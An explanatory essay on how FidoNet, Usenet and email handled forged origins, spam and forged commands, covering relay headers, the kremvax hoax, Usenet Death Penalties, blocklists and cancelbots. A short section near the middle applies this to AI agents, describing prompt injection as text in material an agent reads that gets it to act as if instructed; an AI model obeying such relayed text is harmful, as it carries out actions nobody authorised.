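# Trust, Spam and Forged Origins in FidoNet, Usenet and Email, and What They Suggest for AI Agents

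## How messages travelled on the three networks, and what could be forged

FidoNet, Usenet and email carry messages between computers that belong to different people and organisations. Tom Jennings started FidoNet in 1984 to move messages between his bulletin board and a friend's. A bulletin board was a computer that callers reached by modem. Tom Truscott, Jim Ellis and Steven Bellovin had designed Usenet a few years earlier as a public discussion system for the large shared computers of universities and companies. Email is older than both, and most of it now moves by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), a set of rules for passing messages from one machine to the next.

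None of the three networks had a central computer that every message passed through. The sender's system sent a message to another system, which stored it and sent it on. A system that passes on messages from other systems is a relay, and the person or organisation that runs a system and decides what it accepts and forwards is its operator. Relaying was cheap, and it let thousands of operators take part without any of them running the whole network. But it also meant that the reader's machine often had no contact with the sender's. The reader had to rely on the message and the information sent with it to learn where it came from, and the sender had typed some of that information. A forged origin is a false statement in this information about who sent the message or where it entered the network.

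### FidoNet

Each FidoNet system had a numeric address of the form zone:net/node, standing for continent, city and individual machine, so 1:105/42 was node 42 of net 105 in North America. A weekly file called the nodelist gave the telephone number of every recognised system. Any operator could therefore call any other directly, as Randy Bush explained in *FidoNet* (1993), when the network had over 20,000 nodes. But long-distance calls cost money, so private messages, called netmail, usually went through relays.

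When a caller in New York writes to somebody on a board in San Francisco, the New York system calls San Francisco's inbound host and hands over everything it has for the city in a single call. The host then passes each message to the right board. A message to Australia can pass through two gateways. The sender's system delivers it to 1:1/3, the North American gate to Oceania, which sends it to 3:3/1 for delivery within Australia. *Fidonet Electronic Mail Protocol* (1985) describes the transfers as automatic and unattended. FidoNet's 1989 policy document warned that a user who sent a "private" message had no control over how many systems it passed through. The policy forbade operators to alter mail in transit, but it relied on them to comply.

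Public messages, or echomail, were instead copied from system to system. Jeff Rush, an operator in Dallas, wrote the first echomail programs in the winter of 1985–86 so that local operators could share a discussion. *FTS-0004 EchoMail Specification* (Hartman, 1987) describes how a message spreads. A caller enters it in a conference on one board, and that board's software exports a copy to each system linked to it for that conference. Each of those systems imports the message and exports it to its own links. The copies would circulate forever if nothing stopped them, so the software attaches lines of control information.

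Software on the originating system adds an Origin line near the bottom of the message, giving the name and address of the board where it started, for example `* Origin: The Conference Mail BBS (1:132/101)`. The SEEN-BY lines list every system that has already received the message. A relay sends the message only to linked systems missing from that list, and adds them to it. The PATH line, new and optional in 1987, lists only the systems that processed the message, in order.

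Hartman wanted PATH to help trace duplicate messages. If A sends a message to B and C, and both are linked to D, neither finds D in its SEEN-BY list, so both send D the message. In a conference with many participants nobody could map all the links, but a PATH reading `107/6 107/312 107/528 107/312 132/101` shows that the message went through 107/312 twice and that 107/528 had probably sent it back by mistake. The lines were meant for finding faulty connections, and they are reliable only if every system writes them honestly. They are ordinary text with no signature, so a sender with the right software could put another board's address in the Origin line. Software could also make the origin unclear without any intent to deceive. *FSC-0068*, a FidoNet technical document, warns that some gateways to other networks add their own Origin line and relabel the old one.

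FidoNet-style networks still exist, and the manual for the bulletin-board program Maximus describes how operators guard against forgery. According to Maximus' *Echomail*, anyone who can send a board a packet can inject messages into any of its conferences unless the operator turns on a setting that rejects systems not listed for that conference. The manual also recommends a password on packets from the hub, the system from which a board gets its mail, so that nobody can impersonate the hub. The password protects only that link, so a packet with the right password can still contain a message with a false Origin line if the hub accepted that message from another system.

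### Usenet

A Usenet article goes to one or more newsgroups, public discussions organised by topic, and spreads by flooding. Each server offers the articles it accepts to several neighbours, which offer them to theirs, until every server that carries the newsgroup has a copy. Several neighbours therefore offer a server the same article. *Netnews Architecture and Protocols* (Allbery and Lindsey, 2009), the technical standard for Usenet, requires each server to record the message identifiers it has seen and refuse repeats.

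Each server also adds its own name to the front of the article's Path line. If Pat posts an article on machine A, and it goes through B to C, it arrives with the Path `C!B!A!pat`, read from right to left. The line helps people trace faults, and servers use it to avoid sending an article back to a site that has already had it. Allbery and Lindsey describe how a poster can exploit this to hide an article from a site, by writing the site's name into the Path before posting. A false entry in FidoNet's SEEN-BY list ought to work the same way.

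The 2009 standard tightened the Path somewhat by letting a server record whether the name at the front of the line matched the machine that made the connection. Two exclamation marks mean the name matched. MISMATCH means it did not, and the server adds the name or network address it expected for that machine. SEEN means the server did not check, and POSTED marks the point where the article entered the network. A malicious server can forge the Path, including these marks. Allbery and Lindsey write that on large networks where operators cannot count on one another to check, "articles may be trivially forged and widely read".

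### Email

An email, like a letter, has an envelope. The RFC Editor's *UUCP mail interchange format standard* separates the envelope, which holds the information machines need to deliver the email, from the message, a header and body meant for the sender and recipient.

Suppose Ann writes from her firm to Ben at a university. Her mail program gives the message to the firm's mail server, which connects to the university's server. The firm's server first sends the envelope, which consists of Ben's address and a return address for error notices. It then sends the message itself, which has a header with From, To and Subject fields, followed by the body. Ben's mail program shows him the From field. The return address travels outside the message, as Bernstein explains in *Internet mail message header format*, and ends up in a field called Return-Path when the message reaches a mailbox. Few people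 look at that field. The return address and the From address can differ for honest reasons, for instance when a firm pays a contractor to send its newsletter and the contractor collects the error notices.

SMTP itself checks neither address. Debian's *forgeries*, a manual page on how easy it is to fake mail, says that senders can put whatever they want in the From, Sender, Return-Path and Message-ID fields, and that they can fake a From field simply by typing it in.

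A message may pass through relays between the firm and the university. A relay passes mail on without changing it except to add trace information, according to the definition in the IETF's *Trace header field related text in rfc5321bis*, a discussion among the people who maintain the email standards. In practice, this information is a Received line, which each receiving machine adds to the top of the message to record where it came from. The rules in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia forbid mail programs to change the Received lines that earlier machines added. An administrator can combine these lines with the machines' logs to trace the message back one hop at a time. Debian's page says this works only if every administrator on the way is cooperative and competent, every machine on the way is secure, and the sender has not broken the security of the underlying network.

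The advice has not changed much. Klensin and Murchison (2026) write in the draft standard *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* that Received fields are easily created and do not warrant automatic trust. Email has since gained mechanisms, including SPF, DKIM and DMARC, that let a domain's owner vouch for its mail.

| Network | What the sender's side writes | What each relay adds |
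|---|---|---|
| FidoNet echomail | Sender's name, subject, text, Origin line | Entries in SEEN-BY and, where supported, PATH |
| Usenet | From, Newsgroups, Subject, text, the right-hand end of the Path | Its own name at the front of the Path |
| Email | From, Sender, Message-ID, text, the envelope's return address | A Received line at the top |

The division in the table is not strict, because a forger can also fill in the right-hand column before sending a message, listing relays that never handled it or do not exist. The next honest relay then adds a true entry on top of the false ones. An operator can rely on the entry that his or her own system wrote about the neighbour that handed over the message, but the older entries are second-hand and may be false.

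### Spam, forged origins and forged commands

Abuse on these networks came in three kinds, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about the others.

Spam is a problem of volume. A spammer may be honest about who is writing, but sends too much, and other people pay to carry it. Hartman complained in 1987, well before "spam" was a common word, that most users did not realise each echomail message cost many operators money, not just their own operator. In his example, a system that takes in 200 messages a day and passes them to four or five others has to send 800 to 1,000 messages a day, and unwanted messages are copied along with the rest.

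A single message with a forged origin can do harm. Allbery and Lindsey mention posters who put somebody else's real address on an inflammatory article so that the angry replies go to that person. They also mention complainants who doctor a copy of an article and send it to the administrator of the system where it was posted, hoping to get the author thrown off. They advise administrators to fetch a genuine copy from their own server before acting.

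A forged command can make other people's machines act. Usenet's control messages are articles with a Control field that requests an action from servers, such as creating or removing a newsgroup or deleting an article (a cancel). Each server's operator decides which requests to honour.

To decide well, the operator has to both authenticate the message, which means checking that it comes from whom it names, and authorise it, which means deciding whether that sender may have the requested action carried out. A student who signs a request with his real name, and can prove it, still has no authority to remove a newsgroup from servers around the world. In 2009 Usenet had no standard method of authentication for control messages, and Allbery and Lindsey left authorisation to each operator's local policy. They also record a cruder attack, in which people successfully attacked some news servers by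 putting Unix shell code, commands for the machine's operating system, into the Control field. The attacker did not need to impersonate anyone, because the software handled incoming text carelessly.

### Why Usenet's designers left authentication out

Steven Bellovin (2018) reports in *Usenet, Authentication, and Engineering* that in 1979 he, Truscott and Ellis understood that they could not safely offer functions such as deleting articles without authentication. They also knew of public-key cryptography, in which each party keeps one key secret and publishes another. Anyone with the public key can check a signature that only the holder of the secret key could have made. They had read Martin Gardner's column about it in the August 1977 *Scientific American* and the technical paper by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. The version of Unix on which Usenet ran also came with a public-key encryption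 command they could have built on.

The three had no way to tell whether a public key belonged to the site named on it. Today a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for keys, would sign a certificate confirming that it did. The idea of certificates already existed, but the three had not heard of it, and there were no authorities to issue them. They also did not know how long a key had to be. The estimates in the early papers turned out to be too low, and the algorithm in the Unix command lasted no more than a few years.

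Their next idea was for each site to authenticate only its neighbours, the machines with which it exchanged telephone calls. This fails against a forger who claims to be several hops away. Bellovin's example is a famous prank from 1 April 1984, when an article in the name of Konstantin Chernenko, the Soviet leader, announced that the USSR had joined Usenet. Its Path was `mcvax!moskvax!kremvax!chernenko`. Piet Beertema of the CWI research institute in Amsterdam, whose machine mcvax was the gateway to continental Europe, had written the article and made up the two machines in Moscow.

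Beertema describes the method in *The kremvax hoax*. He arranged for all mail to moskvax to go to his own mailbox, switched off the program that exchanged files with other sites, posted the article, and rewrote its header, trying to allow for the time difference between Moscow and Amsterdam. Then he switched the program back on and started all his connections to spread the article as fast as possible. He received many replies, some from people who believed it. One reader pointed out that people could find the machine responsible by comparing paths, and another noted that the Path line seemed to implicate mcvax. A third objected that a forger able to invent two sites would hardly have left his own in. Readers could not settle the question from the Path, because an article that mcvax had really relayed from Moscow would have carried the same line. A neighbouring site that checked mcvax's identity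 would have found it genuine. Beertema admitted the hoax after two weeks, when some people had begun to worry about the telephone charges for the discussion.

The joke became a tradition. *Warning* (1991), an article posted under the name of Gene Spafford of Purdue University, cautioned readers about forged messages on April Fools' Day. Its own Path header listed machines called "moscvax" and "perdue".

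Users could also bypass the neighbour checks entirely. The Usenet software passed an article on by using uux, a general Unix command, to run a program called rnews on the next machine. Any knowledgeable user could run the same command and send the next site a fake control message without going through the Usenet software's checks. Bellovin argues that even if uux could have been secured, sites would not have adopted the fix. Some were unwilling even to make the minor configuration change that allowed rnews to run, so the designers had to provide a workaround.

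So they built no authentication. Bellovin says a half-measure would have given people "the illusion of protection but not the reality". He still thinks this was the right choice in 1979, though not necessarily later. Early users were mostly computer science students and employees of large technical companies, and if one of them went too far, the school or employer could step in. Bellovin expected the network to reach 50 to 100 sites and one or two articles a day; he now cites about 74 million posts a day. As the network grew, it gained more users who meant harm and more who had no school or employer to answer to. The software version that introduced control messages came out in 1981. Dennis Ritchie of Bell Labs told Bellovin the following year that it was "a tool of the devil", yet it was in use for a long time before anyone abused cancels on a large scale.

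This account is one man's defence of his own decision, written nearly forty years later, and he warns that memory can be unreliable. Later history gives it some support. By 2009 certificates were common and Usenet no longer depended on uux, but that year's standard still defined no official signature for control messages and only mentioned unofficial ones in common use. Ignorance of certificates therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Getting thousands of independent operators to install the same check seems to have been at least as hard as devising one.

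### AI agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as sending messages or running commands, on someone's behalf. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, that gets the agent to follow it as an instruction. Agents that pass instructions to one another are relays, and the same three problems arise: an agent can send a great many messages, the last agent in a chain may have only the relayed text as evidence of who made the original request, and that text may trigger an action that nobody authorized to request it had requested. Usenet put commands in a separate field, but a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text.

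## Making each operator answer for its users

FidoNet, Usenet and email each had too many users for anyone to check, but every message entered through some operator's system, and there were far fewer operators than users. Only the operator knew which account had sent a message, who paid for the account and how to close it. One view is therefore that each operator should answer for whatever enters through its system, and that the others should stop accepting messages from any operator that refuses.

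Holding operators responsible for their users requires no cryptography. A reader who can't identify a message's author can still complain to the operator where it entered the network, if someone can trace it there. Every operator can at least identify the neighbour that handed it the message. The operator where it entered is usually easier to find than the author and has more to lose, because all its users suffer if the rest of the network shuns it. The main objection to this approach is that most of those users have done nothing wrong.

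### FidoNet: the nodelist as a membership roll

FidoNet turned the idea into written rules. In June 1989, when the network had over 5,000 systems, the volunteers who ran it adopted Policy 4. A system was a member if it had an entry in the nodelist. A new operator had to agree to the policy and apply by netmail to the coordinator of the local network, giving a name, a voice telephone number and the system's number. The coordinator could not assign an address until the request arrived over FidoNet, which showed that the applicant's system worked. Nobody had to verify the applicant's name, but the coordinator had a telephone number for every member, and a system that stopped answering soon lost its entry.

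A network coordinator usually looked after one local calling area and answered to a regional coordinator, who answered to a zone coordinator, with an international coordinator at the top. Coordinators at each level compiled the list entries from the level below and passed them up. Anyone with a complaint about a system could therefore find the person able to remove it from the list.

Operators were responsible for all traffic that entered FidoNet through their systems. The policy's wording was "If a user is annoying, the sysop [system operator] is annoying". This responsibility also covered traffic from points, which were small unlisted systems that connected through a listed one, and from other networks for which the system served as a gateway. A gateway had to mark each outside message with its own node number as the origin, and also had to carry mail from FidoNet to the other network.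 If an outside message broke the rules, the gateway's operator had to correct the problem.

The gateway rule avoided much of the problem of forged origins. FidoNet treated a message from another network as coming from the gateway, so nobody inside FidoNet had to find out who had really written it. Gateways that relabelled the Origin line made authors harder to trace, but if the new label truthfully named the gateway, recipients had someone they could reach with a complaint.

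Relays in the middle had fewer duties. They could read passing traffic to check for illegal or commercial use, and the rules barred operators from sending encrypted mail through them without permission from every system on the route. An operator who had agreed to carry mail and then objected to a message had to return it, with an explanation, to the operator of the system where it had entered the network. This sent the complaint to the responsible person and made it harder for a relay to censor mail unnoticed.

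The policy's standards of conduct were deliberately vague. Operators were not to annoy others excessively or be too easily annoyed. Coordinators decided what was excessive, and were supposed to tolerate a newcomer's mistakes until somebody had pointed them out. As an example of an exception, the policy gave deliberately falsifying mail, which was probably serious enough for action at the first offence.

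The heaviest sanction was excommunication, meaning removal from the nodelist. Removal alone did not stop an operator from sending mail, because a node number was needed only to receive it. The policy even suggested a dummy address for applicants to use while they waited for a number, and a removed operator still had a modem and last week's list of telephone numbers. The policy therefore also punished helpers. An operator who gave an excommunicated friend a feed of echomail would probably lose his or her own listing, and the list worked as a barrier only because operators had something to lose by ignoring it.

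An operator with a grievance had to contact the other operator directly before complaining to a coordinator. The complaint needed verifiable evidence, generally copies of messages. Coordinators had 30 days to decide, and the loser had two weeks to appeal to the next level, which relied on the documents already supplied and did not investigate afresh. This made the process vulnerable to forgery, because a copy of an echomail message is plain text that the complainant could have edited, and the appeal would rest on the same copy.

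Policy 4 ends with eight case histories, and the "Case of the Busy Beaver" is the closest to spam. A shop that ran a FidoNet system was making "bombing runs", sending one advertisement to a great many systems. The network coordinator, annoyed at having to handle the traffic, asked the shop to leave the network. The shop then applied to the regional coordinator, who listed it as an independent node in the same region. The local network no longer had to carry the outgoing advertisements, but the shop stayed in the nodelist and could go on sending them. The decision makes some sense, because the policy restricted commercial mail so that volunteers would not have to subsidise a business, but it did little for the people receiving the advertisements.

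Other coordinators were stricter. In the "Case of the Crooked Node", a network coordinator removed an operator who used netmail for unethical business, and the regional coordinator refused to list him as an independent after checking with the network coordinator. In another case, an operator misused file attachments to make several local boards mail him their user files. This was closer to a forged command than to spam, and he lost his listing only after he had the files and the boards' operators had complained. An operator who flooded his network with echomail reached a compromise that limited him to twenty routed messages a night. None of the eight cases involves a forged sender. They were chosen to instruct, so they can't show how often the system worked, but in one of them an advertiser got past a coordinator by asking the coordinator one level up.

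FidoNet operators supported these rules with passwords on mail packets and with session passwords, which the caller's software gave at the start of a call. With these passwords, an operator could identify which neighbour had delivered a bad message and complain there first, but tracing the message further depended on that neighbour's records and goodwill.

### Usenet: refusing a whole provider

A site joined Usenet by finding a neighbour willing to exchange articles with it. Usenet had no nodelist, so no official could remove a site from the network. Enough operators had to act together to shun a site, and they called this the Usenet Death Penalty.

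Skirvin (1999), in *Cancel Messages*, describes a passive and an active form of the penalty. In the passive form, participating operators set their servers to refuse any article with the offending site's name in its Path. The articles still spread among servers that accept them, so the penalty has little effect unless many servers take part, or the large ones that pass on most of the traffic do. In the active form, volunteers send out a cancel for every article from the site, and any server that honours cancels deletes the article. Skirvin reports that administrators widely accepted the passive form as each site's own business, but that the active form was much more controversial.

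Much of that controversy was about consent. An operator had to choose to join a passive penalty, but joined an active one by default. Opting out was easy for those who knew how. A commenter on Slashdot's *@Home Gets the Usenet Death Penalty* (2000) pointed out that the cancels had "udpcancel" in their Path, so an operator could refuse everything with that name.

Tom W. Bell of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the best defence of the practice. In *Netcom faces Usenet Death Penalty*, Bell (1998) called it self-regulation at its best, because informed people were using their right not to associate with those who broke the network's customs. He objected to reporters calling it automatic, since every administrator could ignore the cancels. But one of the news stories he criticised quoted Paul Vixie, a network engineer who honoured such cancels, as saying that most news administrators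 did not know what a cancel message was. If Vixie was right, most servers took part without anyone deciding that they should. Bell answered that ignorance was no excuse, and that an administrator who honoured a penalty without considering the reasons was arguably negligent. That seems a reasonable standard of conduct, but Bell in effect conceded that many administrators were not meeting it.

#### UUNET, August 1997

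The best-known case began at 5 p.m. Pacific time on 1 August 1997, when a loose coalition of administrators started cancelling every Usenet article, spam or not, from UUNET's dial-up accounts. UUNET described itself as the world's largest internet service provider. According to Tech Monitor, the organisers said that between a third and a half of all recent Usenet spam had come through UUNET. Tech Monitor's own test messages disappeared straight away.

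CNN's *SPAMMING LEADS TO UUNET 'DEATH PENALTY'* (1997) reports that one of the administrators involved said his system had just processed a million messages for the first time, of which 40 percent were spam, 40 percent were cancels and 20 percent were legitimate. The coalition's spokesman, Dennis McClain-Furmansky, said that about half the cancels were for spam from UUNET's dial-up accounts. If that share held for the administrator's system, it was handling about as many cancels for UUNET spam as legitimate messages. These figures are consistent with one another, but they all come from people taking part in the penalty.

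The organisers complained that UUNET did not act on reports. A Reuters story carried by CNN quotes Brian Moore, a system administrator in Britain, as saying that he had sent about fifty complaints in a week and received only form letters. McClain-Furmansky contrasted UUNET with Bell Atlantic, another provider, which had acted as soon as administrators warned it of a penalty.

In an announcement on 5 August, UUNET (1997) replied that the group had mistakenly accused it of ignoring complaints. It said it had a zero-tolerance policy, and that more than 99 percent of its spam investigations involved a reseller, a smaller company that sold access to UUNET's network under its own name. UUNET helped identify the spammer, and the reseller then applied its own rules. This would have been no defence under FidoNet's policy, which made the operator at the entry point responsible for everyone behind it.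 The announcement also listed a mailbox for abuse reports. Two days later, wb8foz (1997) complained in *spam relaying by the big boys*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, that the mailbox had sent automatic replies and had stopped working altogether late the previous week.

UUNET promised technology to identify the source of a spam, and it stopped relaying other people's mail to destinations outside its network. It also began refusing news articles from senders it could not authenticate. According to a covering note to customers, this meant that people with single-user dial-up accounts could no longer post through UUNET's news servers until the company had a way to authenticate them. For a time, then, the remedy blocked posts from some of the same kind of customers as the penalty had.

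The organisers lifted the penalty on 6 August. *Vigilantes Grant UUNET Stay of Execution* (1997) quotes them as citing a "dramatic decrease" in spam from UUNET, without a number. McClain-Furmansky attributed the fall to action by UUNET and restraint by its users, but also to more aggressive cancelling and filtering at other sites and to some spammers moving to other providers. Insofar as spammers had moved, Usenet as a whole received no less spam. Opponents of the penalty then used cancels to suppress the announcement that it was over.

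Company executives called the penalty "digital terrorism", and UUNET said it would refer the matter to law enforcement. After the penalty ended, an official repeated that the organisers had broken the law, but was vague about which one. According to a list of questions and answers from the organisers' side, which a reader quoted on Slashdot in 2000, the US Justice Department and the FBI had both found that nobody had broken the law, since no one had attacked UUNET's equipment and other sites had no duty to carry its messages. In the Reuters story on CNN's site, Dave Hayes, who represented a free-speech group called the Freedom Knights, described the penalty as by far the worst act of censorship the network had seen.

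#### Excite@Home, January 2000

In January 2000 administrators threatened Excite@Home, a provider of internet access over television cable. According to Internet News' *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home* (2000), spammers were exploiting proxies on the company's network. A proxy is a program that passes on connections for other computers, so a message sent through one appears to come from the machine running it. Some customers had misconfigured their proxies, which let strangers use them. Grice (2000), in *Usenet may block Excite at Home users*, reports the company's defence that some of the spam that seemed to come from its subscribers came from elsewhere.

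The organisers did not accept this as an excuse, and there is a good argument for their position. They could not reach the spammers or repair thousands of home computers, but Excite@Home could find the faulty proxies and block them. A commenter on Slashdot said Road Runner, a rival cable company, already checked its customers' machines for such openings. On this view, an operator has to answer for its users' machines even when the users are victims too, because nobody else can act.

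The penalty would also have affected many people who had nothing to do with the spam. Excite@Home had about a million subscribers and estimated that 10 percent of them used Usenet, so about 100,000 people would have been unable to post to much of the network. Rogers and Shaw, two Canadian cable companies that offered the service, would have been penalised too, even though David Ritz, who was organising the penalty, conceded that both generally responded well to complaints. The penalty would not have taken effect on America Online or EarthLink, which did not honour cancels.

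Excite@Home scanned its network and planned to block Usenet posts from subscribers with faulty proxies. The organisers withdrew the threatened Usenet Death Penalty before it took effect, but warned that they would impose it without notice if the abuse returned within a month. Early estimates put spam from the company at a tenth of its level a week earlier, according to The Register's *Excite@Home escapes Usenet Death Penalty* (2000). That figure covers one provider over one week, and it does not show whether the spammers stopped or found proxies elsewhere.

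#### When shunning worked

Most providers gave in quickly. Brown (1996), in *a public complaint against WorkGroup Solutions Inc*, claimed that penalties seldom lasted more than 24 hours. CompuServe changed its rules within a day in November 1997. Netcom acted before a penalty began in February 1998, and its vice president for marketing said in Internet News' *Activists Pressure Netcom to Stop Spam* (1998) that many of its 500,000 customers used Usenet. In December 1999 administrators used the penalty against the two largest providers in India because one user was sending unauthorised cancels. The providers blocked the route the user was exploiting, so the penalty could work against forged commands as well as spam. In 2002 the British broadband service blueyonder stopped its subscribers' Usenet posts from reaching other news providers. According to The Register's *blueyonder escapes Usenet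 death row* (2002), it had in effect imposed the penalty on itself before the deadline.

These cases show that the threat could change a provider's conduct, but they are weaker evidence of its effect on the total amount of spam. In 1998, some of the volunteers who deleted Usenet spam went on strike to make providers do more. Internet News' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs* quotes one of them, Lewis, who compared the work to trench warfare and saw "no significant progress towards ending the war". Earlier threats had led UUNET, CompuServe and Netcom to tighten their controls, but there was always another provider that had not yet been threatened.

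The method also depends on the provider caring whether it stays connected. Google Groups, Google's web service for reading and posting to Usenet, became a major source of spam in 2023. In *Google Groups may finally get (effectively) depeered from Usenet* (2023), the operator of one server describes setting it to refuse everything from the service. Over 24 hours, other servers offered his machine 50,634 text articles, and it rejected 33,779 of them, or two thirds, because they came from Google Groups. He said Google ignored reports of abuse.

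The block worked immediately for the server that used it, but it also removed any genuine articles from Google's users. Levine (2024), in *google groups going away feb 22*, wrote that many servers, including his own, dropped all of Google's messages because picking out the few real ones was not worth the effort. UUNET and Excite@Home had promised to clean up their services, but Google instead announced that from 22 February 2024 its users could no longer post to Usenet and its servers would no longer exchange articles with others. Google's explanation, as reported by OSnews, was that Usenet was declining in popularity and that much of its content was now file sharing and spam. The blocks may have had little to do with the decision, because by 2023 Google probably had few customers who would complain if they lost Usenet, unlike Netcom in 1998.

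Somebody on the mailing list for INN, a widely used Usenet server program, proposed a block on Google Groups. Allbery (2023), who co-wrote the 2009 standard, objected in *UDP Google GRoups*. He wrote that operators could configure INN however they liked, but that he opposed shipping it with a punitive policy already switched on. If INN had shipped with the block, many operators would have joined the penalty without deciding to, which was also the trouble with active penalties in the 1990s.

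### Email: closing relays and publishing blocklists

Email needed a different arrangement, because a mail server usually delivers straight to the recipient's server and there is no shared feed to cut. The early problem was the open relay, a mail server that accepts messages from anyone and delivers them to anyone. Operators had once provided this service to each other as a courtesy. A spammer could give the relay one copy of a message with a long list of recipients, and the relay would make all the deliveries. The connection to each recipient's server came from the relay, which might belong to a university or firm that had never heard of the spammer. Internet Society (2017) dates the first such hijacking of mail servers to 1997, the year UUNET stopped relaying for outsiders and called the practice a common way for spammers to hide.

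Operators close a relay by setting it to accept only mail sent by or addressed to its own users. This rule came first in a list of good practice from RIPE, a forum of network operators in Europe. The document also required providers to be able to trace any email generated on their network back to a particular customer or system, to handle reports of abuse, and to take effective action on those that were proven. As in FidoNet, operators had to be able to say who was responsible for an offence, but did not have to prevent every one.

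Unlike a FidoNet operator, though, a provider earned money from its users, including abusive ones, and a provider that was strict on its own might have lost customers to one that was not. To address this, a second part of RIPE's guidance required providers to use contracts that set out customers' obligations and allowed the provider to withdraw service. It also supplied standard clauses so that no provider could gain a marketing advantage by leaving the obligations vague.

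#### How a blocklist works

Operators could ignore good practice, so others began to share lists of addresses whose mail they would refuse. Dave Rand and Paul Vixie distributed an early one, the Real-time Blackhole List, through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into numeric addresses. Any mail server could already look up names in the DNS, so it could check the list without downloading it.

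Suppose a machine with the address 203.0.113.7 connects to a university's mail server, and the university uses a blocklist published under the name bl.example.org. The check goes as follows:

1. The university's server takes the address of the connecting machine from the connection itself, not from anything written in the message.
2. It reverses the four numbers and adds the name of the list, which gives `7.113.0.203.bl.example.org`.
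3. It looks this name up in the DNS, as it would look up any other name.
4. If the address is on the list, the DNS returns a code in the form of an address, commonly 127.0.0.2. If it is not on the list, the DNS reports that no such name exists.
5. The server applies its operator's policy. It may refuse the message, or treat the listing as one sign of spam among several.

The numbers are reversed because DNS names run from the particular to the general, whereas numeric addresses run the other way.

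The lookup uses the connecting machine's address rather than the From field or the older Received lines, all of which a sender can invent. The machine has to receive the server's replies to deliver a message, so a spammer cannot easily claim somebody else's address. The server can also refuse the message before receiving its text. But the address identifies only the last machine to handle the message. If that machine is an open relay, listing it penalizes its operator for the spammer's conduct. This is deliberate, because the operator is the one who can close the relay.

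#### Who judges the lists

A blocklist moves part of the decision from the operator to whoever maintains the list, and the early maintainers disagreed about what was fair. To find open relays before spammers did, some of them tested other people's servers by trying to send mail through them. Alan Hodgson started a list called Dorkslayers in September 1998 but had to close it by November because his internet provider considered the tests abusive. A successor, ORBS, moved to New Zealand. In August 1999 the organisation behind the Real-time Blackhole List added ORBS's mail servers to its own list because it, too, considered relay testing abusive. A mail operator who subscribed to only one of these two lists was taking a side in the dispute, perhaps without knowing about it.

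The objection about innocent customers applies here as it did on Usenet. A provider's outgoing mail server may carry messages for many thousands of people, and a listing can block them all because a few sent spam. Some maintainers also listed neighbouring addresses that had sent no spam, to pressure a provider that would not act.

Supporters of the lists reply that a maintainer only publishes an opinion about an address, and each receiving operator decides what to do with it on their own equipment. In the Slashdot discussion of 2000, one commenter defended both the lists and the Usenet penalty as a matter of private property, and another argued that the freedom to speak did not override the freedom not to listen. Supporters also point out that when a server refuses a message, the sender normally gets an error notice and can then complain to their provider. Innocent customers thus add to the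 pressure on the operator who can fix the problem.

This reply is a good defense of the right to refuse mail, but a weaker answer to the complaint about harm. A customer who learns that a message has bounced still has not reached the recipient, and may be unable to switch providers because of a contract or because there is no other provider nearby. The reply is also weaker when many operators use the same list, because the list's maintainer can then cut off a network in practice, even though each operator is free to ignore the listing.

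#### What happened when a provider went dark

Cutting off a large source of spam did not always noticeably reduce the amount people received. In September 1997 the American network AGIS acted against its customer Cyber Promotions, one of the best-known senders of bulk email. An operator signing as Dan wrote to a network operators' mailing list that the company seemed to have been out of commission for a week, but that he did not seem to be receiving any less spam. This is only one person's impression, but it fits what McClain-Furmansky had said the month before about spammers moving from UUNET to other services.

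By then spammers had several ways to send mail, and they relied more on other people's home computers as operators closed their relays. The faulty proxies at Excite@Home were an early example. Later, spammers built botnets, which are groups of infected machines controlled from a central server. Botnets make it hard to hold each operator responsible for its users, because the mail enters through thousands of providers at once, each with a few infected customers. A blocklist can include the infected machines, but new ones keep replacing them.

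The control servers were a better target, because there were few of them and they had to stay reachable. Many were at McColo, a hosting company in California. Brian Krebs of the *Washington Post* sent evidence of what McColo hosted to the two companies that connected it to the internet, and on 11 November 2008 they cut it off. The infected computers were still running but no longer received instructions, and by most estimates spam worldwide fell by more than half almost at once.

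The drop was temporary, because the people who ran the botnets moved their control servers to other hosts or built new botnets. By the spring of 2009, spam was back to about its earlier level. The episode is still the clearest evidence that a few operators can greatly reduce abuse across a whole network, though in this case only for some months. The two networks could cut McColo off because it depended on them for its connection, but the hosts to which the botnets moved did not depend on them in this way.

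## Letting volunteers delete abuse: Usenet's cancel messages

Shunning a provider did not remove spam that servers had already accepted. On Usenet, volunteers could delete that spam by sending cancel messages for other people's articles, and for several years in the 1990s this was the network's main defence. They could do this only because anyone could forge a cancel message, so vandals could delete articles just as easily.

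### How a cancel works

As Bortzmeyer notes in *RFC 8315* (2018), a user of a centralised service such as Twitter can log in and delete a post, and nobody sees it again. A Usenet article has no central copy, so its author can only send a cancel message after it, with a line such as `Control: cancel <12345@mid.example>`. The part in angle brackets is the message identifier of the unwanted article. The cancel message follows the article from server to server, and the servers that honour it delete their copies.

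Under the Usenet standard of the time, only an article's author or the local news administrator was allowed to send a cancel for it. Vulis (1995), in *FORGED CANCELS of posts on n.a.n-a.m*, objected that this rule relied on "the honor system". Servers ignored a cancel that did not appear to come from the original poster, according to the *Net Abuse FAQ* (Falk and Southwick, 1998). But the sender of a cancel typed its header, so a stranger could pass this check by copying in the poster's address.

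### The Green Card advertisement and Cancelmoose

On 12 April 1994 (Greenspun, *30th anniversary of spam?*, 2024), two married lawyers from Arizona, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their services to people entering the US Green Card lottery. Entrants only had to mail a postcard with their name and address. The advertisement went to between 5,000 and 6,000 of the 9,000 newsgroups that then existed, according to Goldman's mid-1990s essay *War of the Cancelbots!*

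The lawyers' provider, Internet Direct, received so many complaints that its mail servers kept crashing for two days, and it promptly closed the lawyers' account. They nevertheless posted another advertisement to 1,000 newsgroups in June, as History of Information's *Commercial Spaming Starts with the "Green Card Spam"* recounts. This time Arnt Gulbrandsen, a Norwegian programmer, had written a program to find the copies and send a cancel for each, and the advertisements disappeared within minutes. People called such a program a cancelbot, although a human operator normally chose what it would cancel.

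The lawyers later claimed that an advertisement costing pennies had brought in $100,000 and 1,000 new clients, which gave other advertisers a reason to copy them. They also set up a company, Cybersell, to advertise the same way for others, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020).

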